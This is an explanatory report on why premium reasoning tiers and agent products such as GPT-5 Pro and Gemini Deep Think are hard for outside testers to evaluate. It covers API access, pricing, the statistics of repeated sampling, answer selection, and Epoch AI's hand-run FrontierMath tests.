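# Premium reasoning tiers and agent products that API-based testers cannot run

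## What are these systems, and why can outside testers not simply run them?

Premium reasoning tiers and agent products are paid AI systems that do more work on each request than an ordinary chatbot. Google's Gemini Deep Think and OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro are premium reasoning tiers, while OpenAI's Deep Research and Codex are agent products. Developers released many of these systems first inside an app, where subscribers type requests one at a time, up to a weekly or monthly limit. Most independent AI tests use a program to send the questions and collect the answers. Testers who work that way can often measure the ordinary model on the day it comes out, but may wait months for the stronger version that subscribers already use.

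The program sends requests to the model and receives replies through an application programming interface, or API. A standard API model is the ordinary version that any paying developer can call this way. One example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. It costs developers $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word.

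A premium reasoning tier is a more expensive mode that spends more computation on each answer, and it can use the same model as a cheaper mode. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports the system's tests and safeguards, describes GPT-5 Pro as the GPT-5 thinking model with one setting changed so that it works on a question along several parallel lines. At launch, OpenAI gave developers the thinking model through the API but offered the Pro setting only in ChatGPT.

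In an agent product, a model works through many steps with tools and returns a finished piece of work. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes a product in which a version of the o3 model takes a user's question, searches the web, reads pages and PDFs, changes direction when it finds something unexpected, and returns a cited report after 5 to 30 minutes. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the prompts, tools and memory, and can make the model try again. Someone who tests the model alone therefore tests only part of the product.

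This matters most for dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a system could help cause severe harm, for example in biology or cybersecurity. One such test, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on it with production safeguards switched off, against 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If a tester runs such an evaluation on a weaker version than the one on sale, the result may make the system look safer than it is.

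### How an ordinary automated test works

Suppose a research group wants to test a model on 300 tasks, with ten attempts at each because a model can answer the same question differently each time. A script sends every task to the model with the same instructions, tools and reasoning effort, and saves each reply with the settings that produced it. A grading program then compares the replies with an answer key or, where no short key exists, passes them to a second model with a marking guide. For example, OpenAI graded GPT-5's factual accuracy by having its o3 model split each response into separate claims and check them against the web in batches of ten.

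Testers need repeated attempts at each task to calculate some of the scores that developers report. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering software, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. The second figure is an example of pass@k, the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k attempts. OpenAI used a stricter measure when it launched o1 pro mode, the premium version of its first reasoning model, and counted a question as solved only if the system answered it correctly in all four attempts.

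The whole exercise is quick for a standard API model. OpenAI's developer page for the model, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, lists limits of 5,000 requests and one million tokens a minute for customers on the lowest usage tier. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, the hidden reasoning behind one reply can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. If each of the 3,000 attempts used 20,000 tokens, nearly all of them output, the run would take about an hour and cost roughly $3,000, or half that with batch processing.

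### Four barriers

Without an API, the script cannot send questions to the model. OpenAI launched the $200 plan that included o1 pro mode on 5 December 2024 (Metz, 2024, *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT*), and the news article *Higher Reasoning* noted at the time that API access was not yet available. Testers had to paste in each question, wait, then copy and file the answer. The research group Epoch AI was still working by hand in October 2025, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4*, because GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI's premium tier, Grok 4 Heavy, had no API when it ran them. Using a program to operate the app and collect answers would break OpenAI's terms, which prohibit the automatic extraction of data (*About ChatGPT Pro tiers*). At 5 to 30 minutes a report, 3,000 Deep Research tasks run one after another would also take between 250 and 1,500 hours.

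Usage limits make testing take much longer still. AIwire's *OpenAI Expands Access to Deep Research* (2025) reported early limits of 100 queries a month on the $200 plan, soon raised to 120, and 10 a month on other paid plans. OpenAI had tested the model behind Deep Research on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 3,000 expert-level questions. An outsider with 100 queries a month would have needed about two and a half years to ask each question once. For GPT-6 Pro, the chat version of the premium tier, Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex* reported in September 2026 that the $100 plan allowed 50 messages a week and the $200 plan 200. The 3,000-attempt test would take 60 weeks on the $100 plan and 15 on the $200 plan. A laboratory could buy ten subscriptions to speed this up, but someone would still have to paste in every request.

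Once a system has an API, price becomes the main obstacle. Crouse (2025) reported in *Have Some Spare Cash?* that o1-pro cost $150 per million input tokens and $600 per million output tokens when it reached the API in March 2025, ten times the rate for o1. At 20,000 output tokens per attempt, the test would cost about $3,600 with o1 and $36,000 with o1-pro. The tenfold markup lasted at least one more generation. On its cloud service, Microsoft charged $20 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens for o3-pro, compared with $2 and $8 for o3 (Microsoft, 2025). Testers also had to rewrite old scripts, because o1-pro was the first OpenAI model to run only on the company's new Responses API, as Willison (2025) noted in *OpenAI platform*.

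OpenAI has since changed how it charges. With GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, "pro" became a setting that developers can turn on for a single request, billed at the model's standard rate per token. Pro requests still cost more because they use many more tokens. OpenRouter, a service that resells access to models, warns that a typical request to GPT-6 Astra costs several times as much in pro mode. Even so, a high price is easier to work around than a missing API. A group with a grant can pay it, and a group without one can run fewer tasks or fewer attempts and get somewhat less precise results.

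Loss of control over prompts, tools and version is the hardest barrier to quantify. Through the API, a tester writes the instructions, chooses the tools and sets the reasoning effort. In the app, the developer has already made most of those choices and can change them. OpenAI notes that it ran its models through the API or in a research environment to produce its GPT-6 Astra results, and that production ChatGPT may give slightly different output because its prompts and tools differ. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) also warns that the company will regularly update the model behind ChatGPT's latest chat option, whereas API snapshots are supposed to stay fixed.

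According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the app automatically switches subscribers on the $200 plan to GPT-5.6 at medium effort once they use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance. If a tester running prompts by hand didn't notice the switch, they would record answers from an older model at a lower setting as GPT-6 Pro's, which could invalidate the test.

The API does not give testers complete control either. They cannot customize GPT-6 Astra's temperature, the setting that governs how much a model's replies vary. OpenAI reports how many reasoning tokens a reply used but withholds the reasoning itself. In September 2026 it fixed a fault in how two GPT-6 models processed images and advised developers to rerun any affected evaluations, though testers at least learned of that change from a public log.

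### Release dates, prices and access

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's changelog and developers' launch posts. The app dates for o3-pro and the Codex preview come from Plushcap, which tracks company blog posts, and the app date for GPT-5.5 Pro comes from AI News Today. The API price for GPT-5 Pro comes from AI Viewer's *OpenAI* listing, and the API price for GPT-5.5 Pro comes from baeseokjae's *GPT-5.5 Pro API Enterprise Guide*. Both are third-party pages. API prices are in dollars per million tokens, with the input price first. A dash means that none of these sources gives the figure.

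| System | App release | API release | Price | Access limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-pro | 5 December 2024 | 19 March 2025 | $200 a month; API $150 / $600 | Pro plan only at launch; Responses API only |
| Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 24 June 2025; shutdown set for 23 July 2026 | $200 a month at launch | 100, then 120 queries a month on Pro; 10 on other paid plans |
| Codex | Command-line tool 16 April 2025; agent preview 16 May 2025 | First Codex model 15 May 2025; managed harness 10 September 2026 | Part of ChatGPT plans, or API token rates | About 5–45 GPT-6 Astra messages per five hours on Plus (late 2026) |
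| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 10 June 2025 | API $20 / $80 (Microsoft's rate) | Responses API only on Microsoft's service |
| Grok 4 Heavy | By October 2025 | None when Epoch AI tested it in October 2025 | – | Web app only at that time |
| ChatGPT agent | By August 2025 | None under that name in the changelog | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | None | – | App only |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 August 2025 | 6 October 2025 | API output $120 | ChatGPT only for its first 60 days |
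| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 4 December 2025 | 12 February 2026, selected users | $250 a month | Google AI Ultra subscribers; API by application |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 24 April 2026 | API $30 / $180 | Pro, Business and Enterprise plans in the app |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | September 2026 | September 2026, as a setting on GPT-6 Astra | Pro plans from $100 a month; API $10 / $50 | 50 or 200 chat messages a week on Pro plans |

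OpenAI's delays in offering API access have shrunk. Deep Research was in the app for 142 days before developers could call a version of it. The delay was 104 days for o1-pro, 60 for GPT-5 Pro and one for GPT-5.5 Pro. Even a two-month delay matters because it falls just after release, when outsiders know least about a system and a warning would be most useful.

Google has moved more slowly. Deep Think appeared in the Gemini app in August 2025, and the Gemini 3 version followed in December for subscribers to a plan that cost $250 a month, according to 9to5Google (2025). On 12 February 2026, Google upgraded the mode and opened an API to researchers, engineers and companies that applied through an interest form, TestingCatalog reported. *Google expands Gemini Deep Think for research, APIs* (Tarre, 2026) described this as the first time Google had offered the mode through its developer interface.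 Outside groups could now automate their tests, but only if Google accepted their application.

### What is still closed in late 2026

OpenAI's reasoning tiers are now largely open to anyone who can pay. API users have been able to call GPT-6.2 Astra since 17 November 2026, while the Pro option in ChatGPT's ordinary chat window still runs on the older GPT-6 Astra. Pro subscribers may also have something that API testers lack.

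API access to agent products is more mixed. In September 2026 OpenAI released a beta Agents API that runs its Codex harness for outside developers, and later that month it added the ability to operate a web browser. In April 2026 OpenAI had marked the API versions of Deep Research for retirement, with a shutdown date of 23 July, while keeping the product in ChatGPT. Developers can still request longer web research from newer models, an option OpenAI added in May 2026 partly for evaluations. Testers can use it to build something similar to Deep Research, but they have to supply their own prompts and surrounding software. OpenAI's changelog lists no API release under the name of ChatGPT agent or the newer ChatGPT Work, an agent for long office tasks.

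Deep Think still appears to be closed to most testers. In February, Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* discussed bringing the mode to researchers and practitioners, starting with the API, but there is no public record of general access since then. There is even less evidence about Grok 4 Heavy, which had no API in October 2025. It is unclear whether xAI has added one since.

Other systems have an API but are not open to the general public. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biological research, only to organisations it has approved, and it requires separate approval for the cybersecurity models in its Daybreak programme. Dangerous capability evaluations matter most in biology and cybersecurity, and independent testers need the developer's permission to run them on these models.

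## How does a premium tier get more out of the same model?

A premium reasoning tier improves a model's answers mainly by using more test-time compute, the computation a system uses while answering rather than during training. The model can reason for longer before it answers, or it can attempt the same question several times, with a final step that picks one attempt or merges them. GPT-5 Pro, Gemini Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy all rely on the second method, called parallel sampling. An outside tester can copy part of it by sending the same question to a standard API model many times.

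### Longer reasoning and parallel sampling

OpenAI's API has an effort setting that controls how long the model reasons, and it goes up to "max" on recent models. At that level, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the model has more time to explore alternatives, run checks and revise its approach. Pro mode is a separate setting, so a developer can ask for pro mode at medium effort or standard mode at maximum effort.

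Readers of safety results can easily confuse maximum reasoning effort with pro mode. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that it runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound. Unless the testers also switch on pro mode, that upper bound applies only to the standard model, and the premium tier could score higher.

Developers cannot lengthen the reasoning indefinitely, because models have a limit on thinking tokens and very long reasoning sometimes makes answers worse. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of having a model make several attempts instead. The researchers gave several models 30 competition mathematics questions and 167 programming problems. In one method, a model answered each question several times from scratch, and the researchers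 took the most common answer or the program that passed the most tests. In the other, the model saw its earlier work before trying again. Starting from scratch worked better in both subjects.

The researchers then looked for the reason. Adding the same selection step to the second method narrowed the gap in programming but did not close it. Prompt length was not the cause, since Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy stayed at about 62% when the team padded its prompts with up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code. But the models did explore less, and fresh attempts are useful largely because they differ from one another. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could see all its earlier programs, its thinking eventually shrank to fewer than 2,000 tokens on average, and models sometimes resubmitted the same solution word for word.

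OpenAI also sells a related setting called ultra, in which four agents work in parallel by default. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% with a single agent and 91.9% with ultra. Its score on BrowseComp, a test of web browsing, rose from 90.4% to 92.2%. These gains look small partly because the single agent already solved most of the tasks. Ultra removed about 28% of the remaining failures on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and about 19% on BrowseComp.

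### What developers disclose

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as "the same underlying model" with a setting that uses parallel test-time compute, which matches the company's earlier account of GPT-5 Pro. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes pro mode more vaguely, as "more model work" before a single final answer, and advises developers that they don't need to ask for several candidate answers themselves. OpenAI does not disclose how many attempts the model makes, whether the attempts share information or how the system arrives at the final answer.

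xAI has given a similar outline of Grok 4 Heavy. In a passage quoted in Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, the company describes several independent agents that work in parallel and then evaluate one another's outputs.

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), Deep Think combines parallel thinking with extra reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It is therefore more than Gemini 2.5 Pro run many times. Google DeepMind used new training techniques with data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving, and also supplied a curated collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems.

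Deep Think scored 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, it scored 87.6%, compared with 74.2%. Nobody outside Google can tell how much of either gain came from parallel thinking and how much from training.

The premium mode's effect is no easier to isolate in later versions. In its launch post, Google credited Gemini 3 Deep Think's benchmark scores to "advanced parallel reasoning", but that does not rule out further training. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* lists 84.6% for that system and 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Because Gemini 3 Pro is from an older generation, the 53.5-point difference does not measure what the premium mode adds.

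### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a task in one attempt. It fails with probability 1 − p. If it makes k independent attempts, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering correctly on each attempt (p = 0.2) and makes eight attempts (k = 8). All eight fail with probability 0.8^8, or about 0.17, so at least one succeeds 83% of the time. But the user receives only one answer. If the selection step picks a correct attempt 70% of the time when one exists, the user gets a correct answer 58% of the time (0.83 × 0.70). That is nearly three times the single-attempt rate, with no change to the model. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) also predicts final accuracy from the chance that a correct response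 exists and the chance that a scoring model picks it.

The formula works well for a single task. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, 2025) checked it against data from 128 mathematics problems and 159 prompts designed to make models break their safety rules. As the number of attempts grew, success on each one rose at the rapid rate the formula predicts.

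Estimating the gain from repeated attempts using a model's average success rate can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose a model has a 0.8 chance of solving each task in one quarter of a test set and no chance on the rest, so its average is 0.2. Eight attempts would solve nearly all of the easy quarter and none of the others, or about 25% of the tasks. A premium tier built on eight attempts could therefore add only about five percentage points, compared with 63 if every task had a 0.2 chance of being solved and the selector were perfect.

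*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that putting the average success rate into the pass@k formula gives an upper bound, and that the true figure is lower whenever tasks differ in difficulty. However many attempts the model makes, pass@k cannot exceed the share of tasks it has some chance of solving.

Real test sets usually contain many tasks between these extremes. If the success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5, the expected share of tasks solved within k attempts is 1 − 1/(k + 1). The model then needs 99 attempts per task to reach 99%, compared with seven if every task had p = 0.5. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the share climbs this slowly when a test has enough tasks with success rates close to zero.

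The table compares the simple forecast with the outcomes of several recent experiments. *LoHoSearch* (2026) tests a model on long web searches, and *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) includes an experiment on school mathematics. The table also includes Gu and colleagues' programming results and the reverse engineering scores that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra. The forecast applies the formula to the single-attempt average, as if all tasks were equally hard.

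| Test | Solved in one attempt | Attempts | Forecast | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search (LoHoSearch), DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.3% | 16 | 79% | 38.3% |
| School mathematics (GSM-Plus) | 49.1% | 2 | 74% | 63.6% |
| Reverse engineering (SRE-Bench), GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 4 | 96% | 68.7% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench), Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2% | 8 | Over 99.9% | 77.8% |
| Reverse engineering (SRE-Bench), GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 4 | Over 99.9% | 99.2% |

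In the two SRE-Bench rows, three more attempts removed only 29% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures but 93% of GPT-6 Astra's. Most of Astra's failures were on tasks it could solve on another try, whereas Sol failed nearly a third of the tasks four times in a row. A tester who runs each task once cannot distinguish these two kinds of failure, and so cannot tell how much a premium tier might add.

### Choosing one answer

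The simplest way to select an answer is majority voting, which means returning the answer that comes up most often. This works if the model's most common answer is the right one. But suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, while its other answers almost never repeat. Eight attempts will include the right answer 94% of the time. A vote over 100 attempts will choose it only about 11% of the time, which is worse than the 30% from a single attempt, and a vote over 1,000 will almost never choose it.

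The same thing happens with yes-or-no questions. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) models two tasks, one that a language model gets right more than half the time and one that it gets right less than half the time. Voting pushes accuracy towards 100% on the first and towards zero on the second. Bay and Yearick find that across a whole test, accuracy with voting levels off at the share of problems where the most common answer is correct, usually within a few dozen attempts.

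Voting also needs answers that can match, and two attempts at an essay or a research plan will rarely be identical. *Think in Parallel, Answer as One* (2025) points out that open-ended problems have no small set of answers to vote on, so some other method has to judge which attempt is best. The system can run tests on code and use a proof checker for formal mathematics. Gu and colleagues got their 77.8% figure by choosing among eight programs using the hidden tests that defined a correct solution. Ordinary users don't have such tests, so the figure is an upper limit on what selection could achieve.

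When there is no reliable way to check answers, a model usually judges them. The GSM-Plus experiment compared several ways of choosing an answer on about 1,300 problems. With two attempts per problem, a perfect selector would have raised accuracy from 49.1% to 63.6%. Majority voting reached only 49.6%, because two answers that disagree tie. A model that scored each answer separately reached 57.0%, and one that compared the two answers directly reached 60.2%. With eight attempts, direct comparison recovered roughly 73% to 81% of the possible gain. Separate scoring did worse partly because the judge often gave several answers its top score.

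Rules of thumb are less dependable. In another experiment in the same paper, choosing the shortest software fix scored 62.8% on one model's attempts and 29.4% on another's.

Selection is harder when correct attempts are rare. If six of eight attempts are right, picking one at random succeeds 75% of the time, but if only one is right, it succeeds 12.5% of the time. LoHoSearch reports results for the harder case, with a model that solved 9.3% of tasks in one attempt. The paper's best selection rule, taking the answer in which the model expressed the most confidence, raised the score to 24.6%. The rule chose a correct answer in about 64% of the cases where one existed, close to the 70% in the worked example.

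Developers can also train a model to combine several attempts or choose among them. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) describes an aggregator that reads several solutions and writes a final one, trained with reinforcement learning that rewards correct results. Unlike a majority vote, it can return an answer that only a minority of the solutions gave. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trains small models to choose an existing attempt instead, citing earlier evidence that merged answers often just copy one of the inputs. A company that sells a premium tier could use either method, or a better one that it has not published.

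### Can a tester imitate a premium tier?

xAI has suggested that a rough imitation is possible. Epoch AI had only limited access to Grok 4 Heavy, and the company advised it to sample the standard Grok 4 several times through the API and look at the best solution.

MathArena, which tests models on mathematics competitions, used an automated version of this idea on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Epoch AI, each model made 32 attempts at a solution, then judged them in pairs in a knockout tournament until one was left for the human graders. Each graded solution therefore took 32 attempts and 31 comparisons. In earlier work on proofs, MathArena had found that this method almost doubled the models' performance.

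This is the closest available test of whether sampling can stand in for Deep Think. With the 32-attempt tournament, which is fairly expensive to run, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%. That is about half of the 60.7% that Google DeepMind reports for Deep Think with no outside selection. The comparison is loose because Google sampled Deep Think through the Gemini app, while MathArena used its own setup for the standard model.

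Extra training or a better method of working on each problem could explain the difference. Lin Yang, a professor at UCLA, reported a result equivalent to 83.3% from the public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only prompts and a more elaborate harness. Epoch AI found this plausible but did not verify it in depth, and noted that five of the six problems were unusually easy that year. If the result holds, the same standard model can score well below or well above Deep Think, depending on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out its best performance. Grok 4's score also rose from 12% to 21% when MathArena switched to a short prompt that xAI had used in training. If testers imitate a premium tier and get a low score, they may therefore have imitated it poorly.

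A good imitation of the premium tier is harder to build because OpenAI withholds its models' reasoning, so an outside selector can compare only the final answers. OpenAI's own selector may be able to use the full reasoning behind each attempt to detect where it went wrong. A tester can ask for a summary of the argument with every answer, but the summary might omit the step that contains the mistake.

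Testers imitating a premium tier also have to guess how many attempts to make. They can estimate this for OpenAI's pro mode, because OpenAI now bills for all the tokens that went into the answer. If a question takes 20,000 tokens in standard mode and 100,000 in pro mode, pro mode did about five attempts' worth of work. But testers who can see that bill can run pro mode directly, so they have little need to imitate it. App-only systems, where an imitation would be most useful, don't provide these token counts. Testers could tune an imitation against OpenAI's pro mode on harmless questions and then apply the same method to another developer's model, though it might not transfer well.

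For tasks with an answer key, testers can put an upper limit on a premium tier's expected score without knowing how it selects its answer. The standard model's pass@k is the score that a perfect selector would get from k attempts. If a premium tier runs the same model at the same reasoning effort, makes no more than k attempts and returns one of them, its expected score cannot exceed pass@k. Testers who already run each task ten times can calculate pass@10 from those runs. To estimate pass@k for larger numbers of attempts, they can use a method from Schaeffer and colleagues that fits a curve to the spread of success rates across tasks. In simulations, it matched the accuracy of the usual approach with 100 to 10,000 times less computation.

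This ceiling is often well above the actual score, as the gap between 38.3% and 24.6% on LoHoSearch shows. A system that merges attempts could also exceed it, for example by joining the correct halves of two failed proofs. Even so, it is a reasonable upper estimate for a tier like GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI describes as the same model with parallel compute. It isn't a reliable estimate for Deep Think, because Google's extra training may have enabled the model to solve tasks that the standard model can't. A tester could sample the standard model thousands of times on such a task and never see a correct answer.

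## What happens when testers run an app-only system by hand?

Testing by hand works fairly well when each task is a single question with a short answer that a program can check. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* describes the fullest example, from October 2025, in which four people entered a whole mathematics benchmark into the Gemini app over several days and got a usable score. The same month, Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro both in ChatGPT and through the API and got the same score each way. Dangerous capability evaluations are much harder to run by hand, because many of them involve long tasks, repeated attempts and requests that a public app will refuse.

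### Deep Think in the Gemini app

The benchmark was FrontierMath, which then had 350 problems, all but twelve unpublished. Tiers 1 to 3 range from advanced undergraduate mathematics to early research. The 50 problems in Tier 4 are harder and can take experts weeks. When Epoch AI tests a model on FrontierMath through the API, its harness lets the model run Python code any number of times and then submit its answer as a short program. Nobody could attach that harness to the Gemini app, so the team used a simpler method.

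The team first wrote a prompt that asked Deep Think to explain its reasoning and finish with a small Python function that returned the answer. On the ten public problems from Tiers 1 to 3, Deep Think did as well with this prompt as with the problem alone, but ten problems are too few to rule out a modest drop in accuracy.

The four evaluators then entered the problems one at a time. For each one, they copied the full response, saved the function as a separate file and took a screenshot to prove that the app was in Deep Think mode. Another evaluator checked the screenshots. The evaluators also set Gemini not to store their conversations or use them for training. If Deep Think gave no response, they tried again, up to ten times, but nine problems never got a response.

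Deep Think solved 29% of the private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 10% of those in Tier 4 (five of 48). Both scores were records at the time. Google commissioned the evaluation, but Epoch AI kept editorial control.

Those scores include answers that a grading program would have rejected. Deep Think did not fully follow the formatting instructions on 19 problems, and the team found nine correct answers when they read those responses.

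| Fault in the response | Problems | Correct answers found |
|---|---|---|
| No Python function | 10 | 4 |
| Two near-identical functions that did not copy out as valid code | 6 | 2 |
| Wrong type of answer object | 2 | 2 |
| Function with the wrong name | 1 | 1 |

The team counted all nine as correct, eight in Tiers 1 to 3 and one in Tier 4. Without them the scores would have been roughly 26% and 8%. The team reasoned that it had asked for Python only for its own convenience, and that anyone reading the chat would have seen the right answer. That standard is sensible for measuring what a user gets, but it is slightly more generous than the one for API models, which score zero if they don't submit a working function, although they can test their code first.

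The nine missing responses probably matter less. If Deep Think had solved all nine, its score across the whole benchmark would have risen by less than three percentage points. They could affect the Tier 4 score more, since each problem there is worth about two points, but the report does not specify how many of the nine were in that tier.

### Errors and costs compared with API testing

The evaluators working by hand lost under 3% of answers, but automated runs can lose more. When Epoch AI tested the standard Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, timeouts and network errors affected 8 of the 48 problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, and the harness generally marked such problems as wrong. An early API run of Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 21 of 290 problems, or 7%, even after at least ten retries on each.

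A script can also test the wrong setting without anyone noticing. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that a bug caused 32 runs of GPT-5 to use medium reasoning effort instead of high. In the Deep Think test, the screenshots guarded against this kind of mistake.

Testers have also fallen back on hand testing for a system that has an API. In January 2026, requests to GPT-5.2 Pro kept timing out in Epoch AI's harness, so the team went back to the ChatGPT website. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems (31%) there.

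The main drawback of working by hand is that testers rarely have time to repeat the test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that testers usually run benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, between 8 and 32 times and average the results. If entering a problem, copying the response and checking the screenshot took a person five minutes, one pass through 350 problems would take about 29 hours, and 32 passes would take more than 900 hours.

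People notice errors that an answer key misses. Epoch AI gave Deep Think two hard problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, ten times each. On one, about a snail crossing a board of hidden monsters, Deep Think gave the correct number in four attempts, but its reasoning was completely wrong every time. A script that checked only the final number would have recorded a 40% success rate. Paata Ivanisvili, a mathematician who tried Deep Think on eight problems from his own research, found that in six of them it cited work that did not exist or did not contain the claimed result. GPT-5 Pro did substantially better on the same problems.

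### GPT-5 Pro in the app and through the API

Epoch AI also ran GPT-5 Pro and Grok 4 Heavy by hand on the 48 private Tier 4 problems. GPT-5 Pro solved six (13%), one more than Deep Think, a difference Epoch AI did not consider statistically significant. Grok 4 Heavy scored lower than both. Three months later, Epoch AI found a fault in its own grader and credited GPT-5 Pro with one more problem, a change as large as its original lead over Deep Think.

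OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. There is little sign that this gave GPT-5 Pro an advantage, since five of the eight problems it solved at least once were among the 20 that Epoch AI had kept from OpenAI.

GPT-5 Pro became available through the API just as the hand tests finished, so Epoch AI ran it again with the usual harness. The model solved six problems in each run. Four were the same, so it solved eight different problems (17%) across the two runs.

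This is the most direct check available on whether hand testing distorts a score, and it shows no sign of a large distortion. But 48 problems are too few to rule one out. A score of six out of 48 is compatible with a true success rate of about 6% to 25%. Comparing two runs on the same problems is more precise, but the app could still be about eight percentage points better or worse than the API, which is a large margin for a system that scores 13%. Halving that margin would take about four times as many problems, or nearly 200.

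The two runs solved partly different problems, but this is weak evidence about the app because two API runs of the same model also differ. In Epoch AI's repeated tests of the standard GPT-5 on Tiers 1 to 3, one run solved 85 problems and two runs together solved 101. If both runs solved about 85, the model solved nearly a third of the 101 problems in only one run. For GPT-5 Pro, the share was four out of eight. If its true rate were the same as GPT-5's, chance alone would produce a share that high more than a fifth of the time.

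### Search, prompts and single runs

The matching scores could also result from differences that cancelled out. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 Pro could search the web, while Epoch AI's usual harness offered Python but no search. However, the harness used a longer prompt that advised the model to plan its approach, check its answer and consider a second method. Search may have raised the app score while the harness raised the API score by a similar amount.

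Web search is allowed on FrontierMath because the private problems are not online, but it can still make a problem easier than its author intended. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro, which Epoch AI tested before release, appeared to skip much of the work on one Tier 4 problem by using a 2011 preprint that the problem's author had not known about. Epoch AI also credits search for most of the 14 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 that only ChatGPT agent had solved by October 2025.

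Search can ruin a test that uses published problems. In a study of Grok 4's mathematics commissioned by xAI, Epoch AI found that Grok 4 Heavy searched so readily that it often found write-ups of the problems the evaluator wanted it to solve unaided. The evaluator could probably have turned search off with an API.

Testers can also struggle to tell whether a system searched. Deep Think had access to search but had trouble with an Olympiad problem about "aquaesulian" functions, a word coined for that problem. Any search for the word would have led to the solution, so Epoch AI inferred that Deep Think had not searched for it.

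The wording of the prompt probably mattered less. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperature settings with an open-weight model on GPQA Diamond. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within normal variation for so few questions.

Token limits may have made more difference. The standard GPT-5, at medium effort, scored 25% on Tiers 1 to 3 with Epoch AI's usual limit and 29% with a limit ten times as high. The higher score equalled Deep Think's record, erasing the premium tier's four-point lead. GPT-5 had hit the usual limit on only 3% of problems, so the extra tokens can't easily explain the whole gain, and some of it was probably luck. Deep Think's 29% also came from a single run, with a margin of about five points either way.

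### What has happened to FrontierMath since

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, partly because many of the problems were faulty. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The team went on to find errors in 42% of them and released a corrected version on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the team corrected twelve Tier 4 problems and removed seven. The October 2025 comparison therefore used a set with errors in 19 of its 50 problems, which may well have distorted the scores more than anything the evaluators did by hand.

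The errors seem to have affected the absolute scores more than the order of the models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that scores rose across the board on the corrected version, but the rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model at the time, led Tier 4 with 88%.

Tier 4 now has 43 problems, 41 of them private, and models can solve nearly all of them. OpenAI reports a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which it rounds to 98% and which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reported on 22 September 2026 that Astra had also solved the last one. OpenAI lists the score under the standard model's name and doesn't mention the Pro setting. Premium tiers scored 10% and 13% on Tier 4 a year earlier, but scores are now so close to the maximum that the benchmark can show almost nothing about what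 a premium tier adds.

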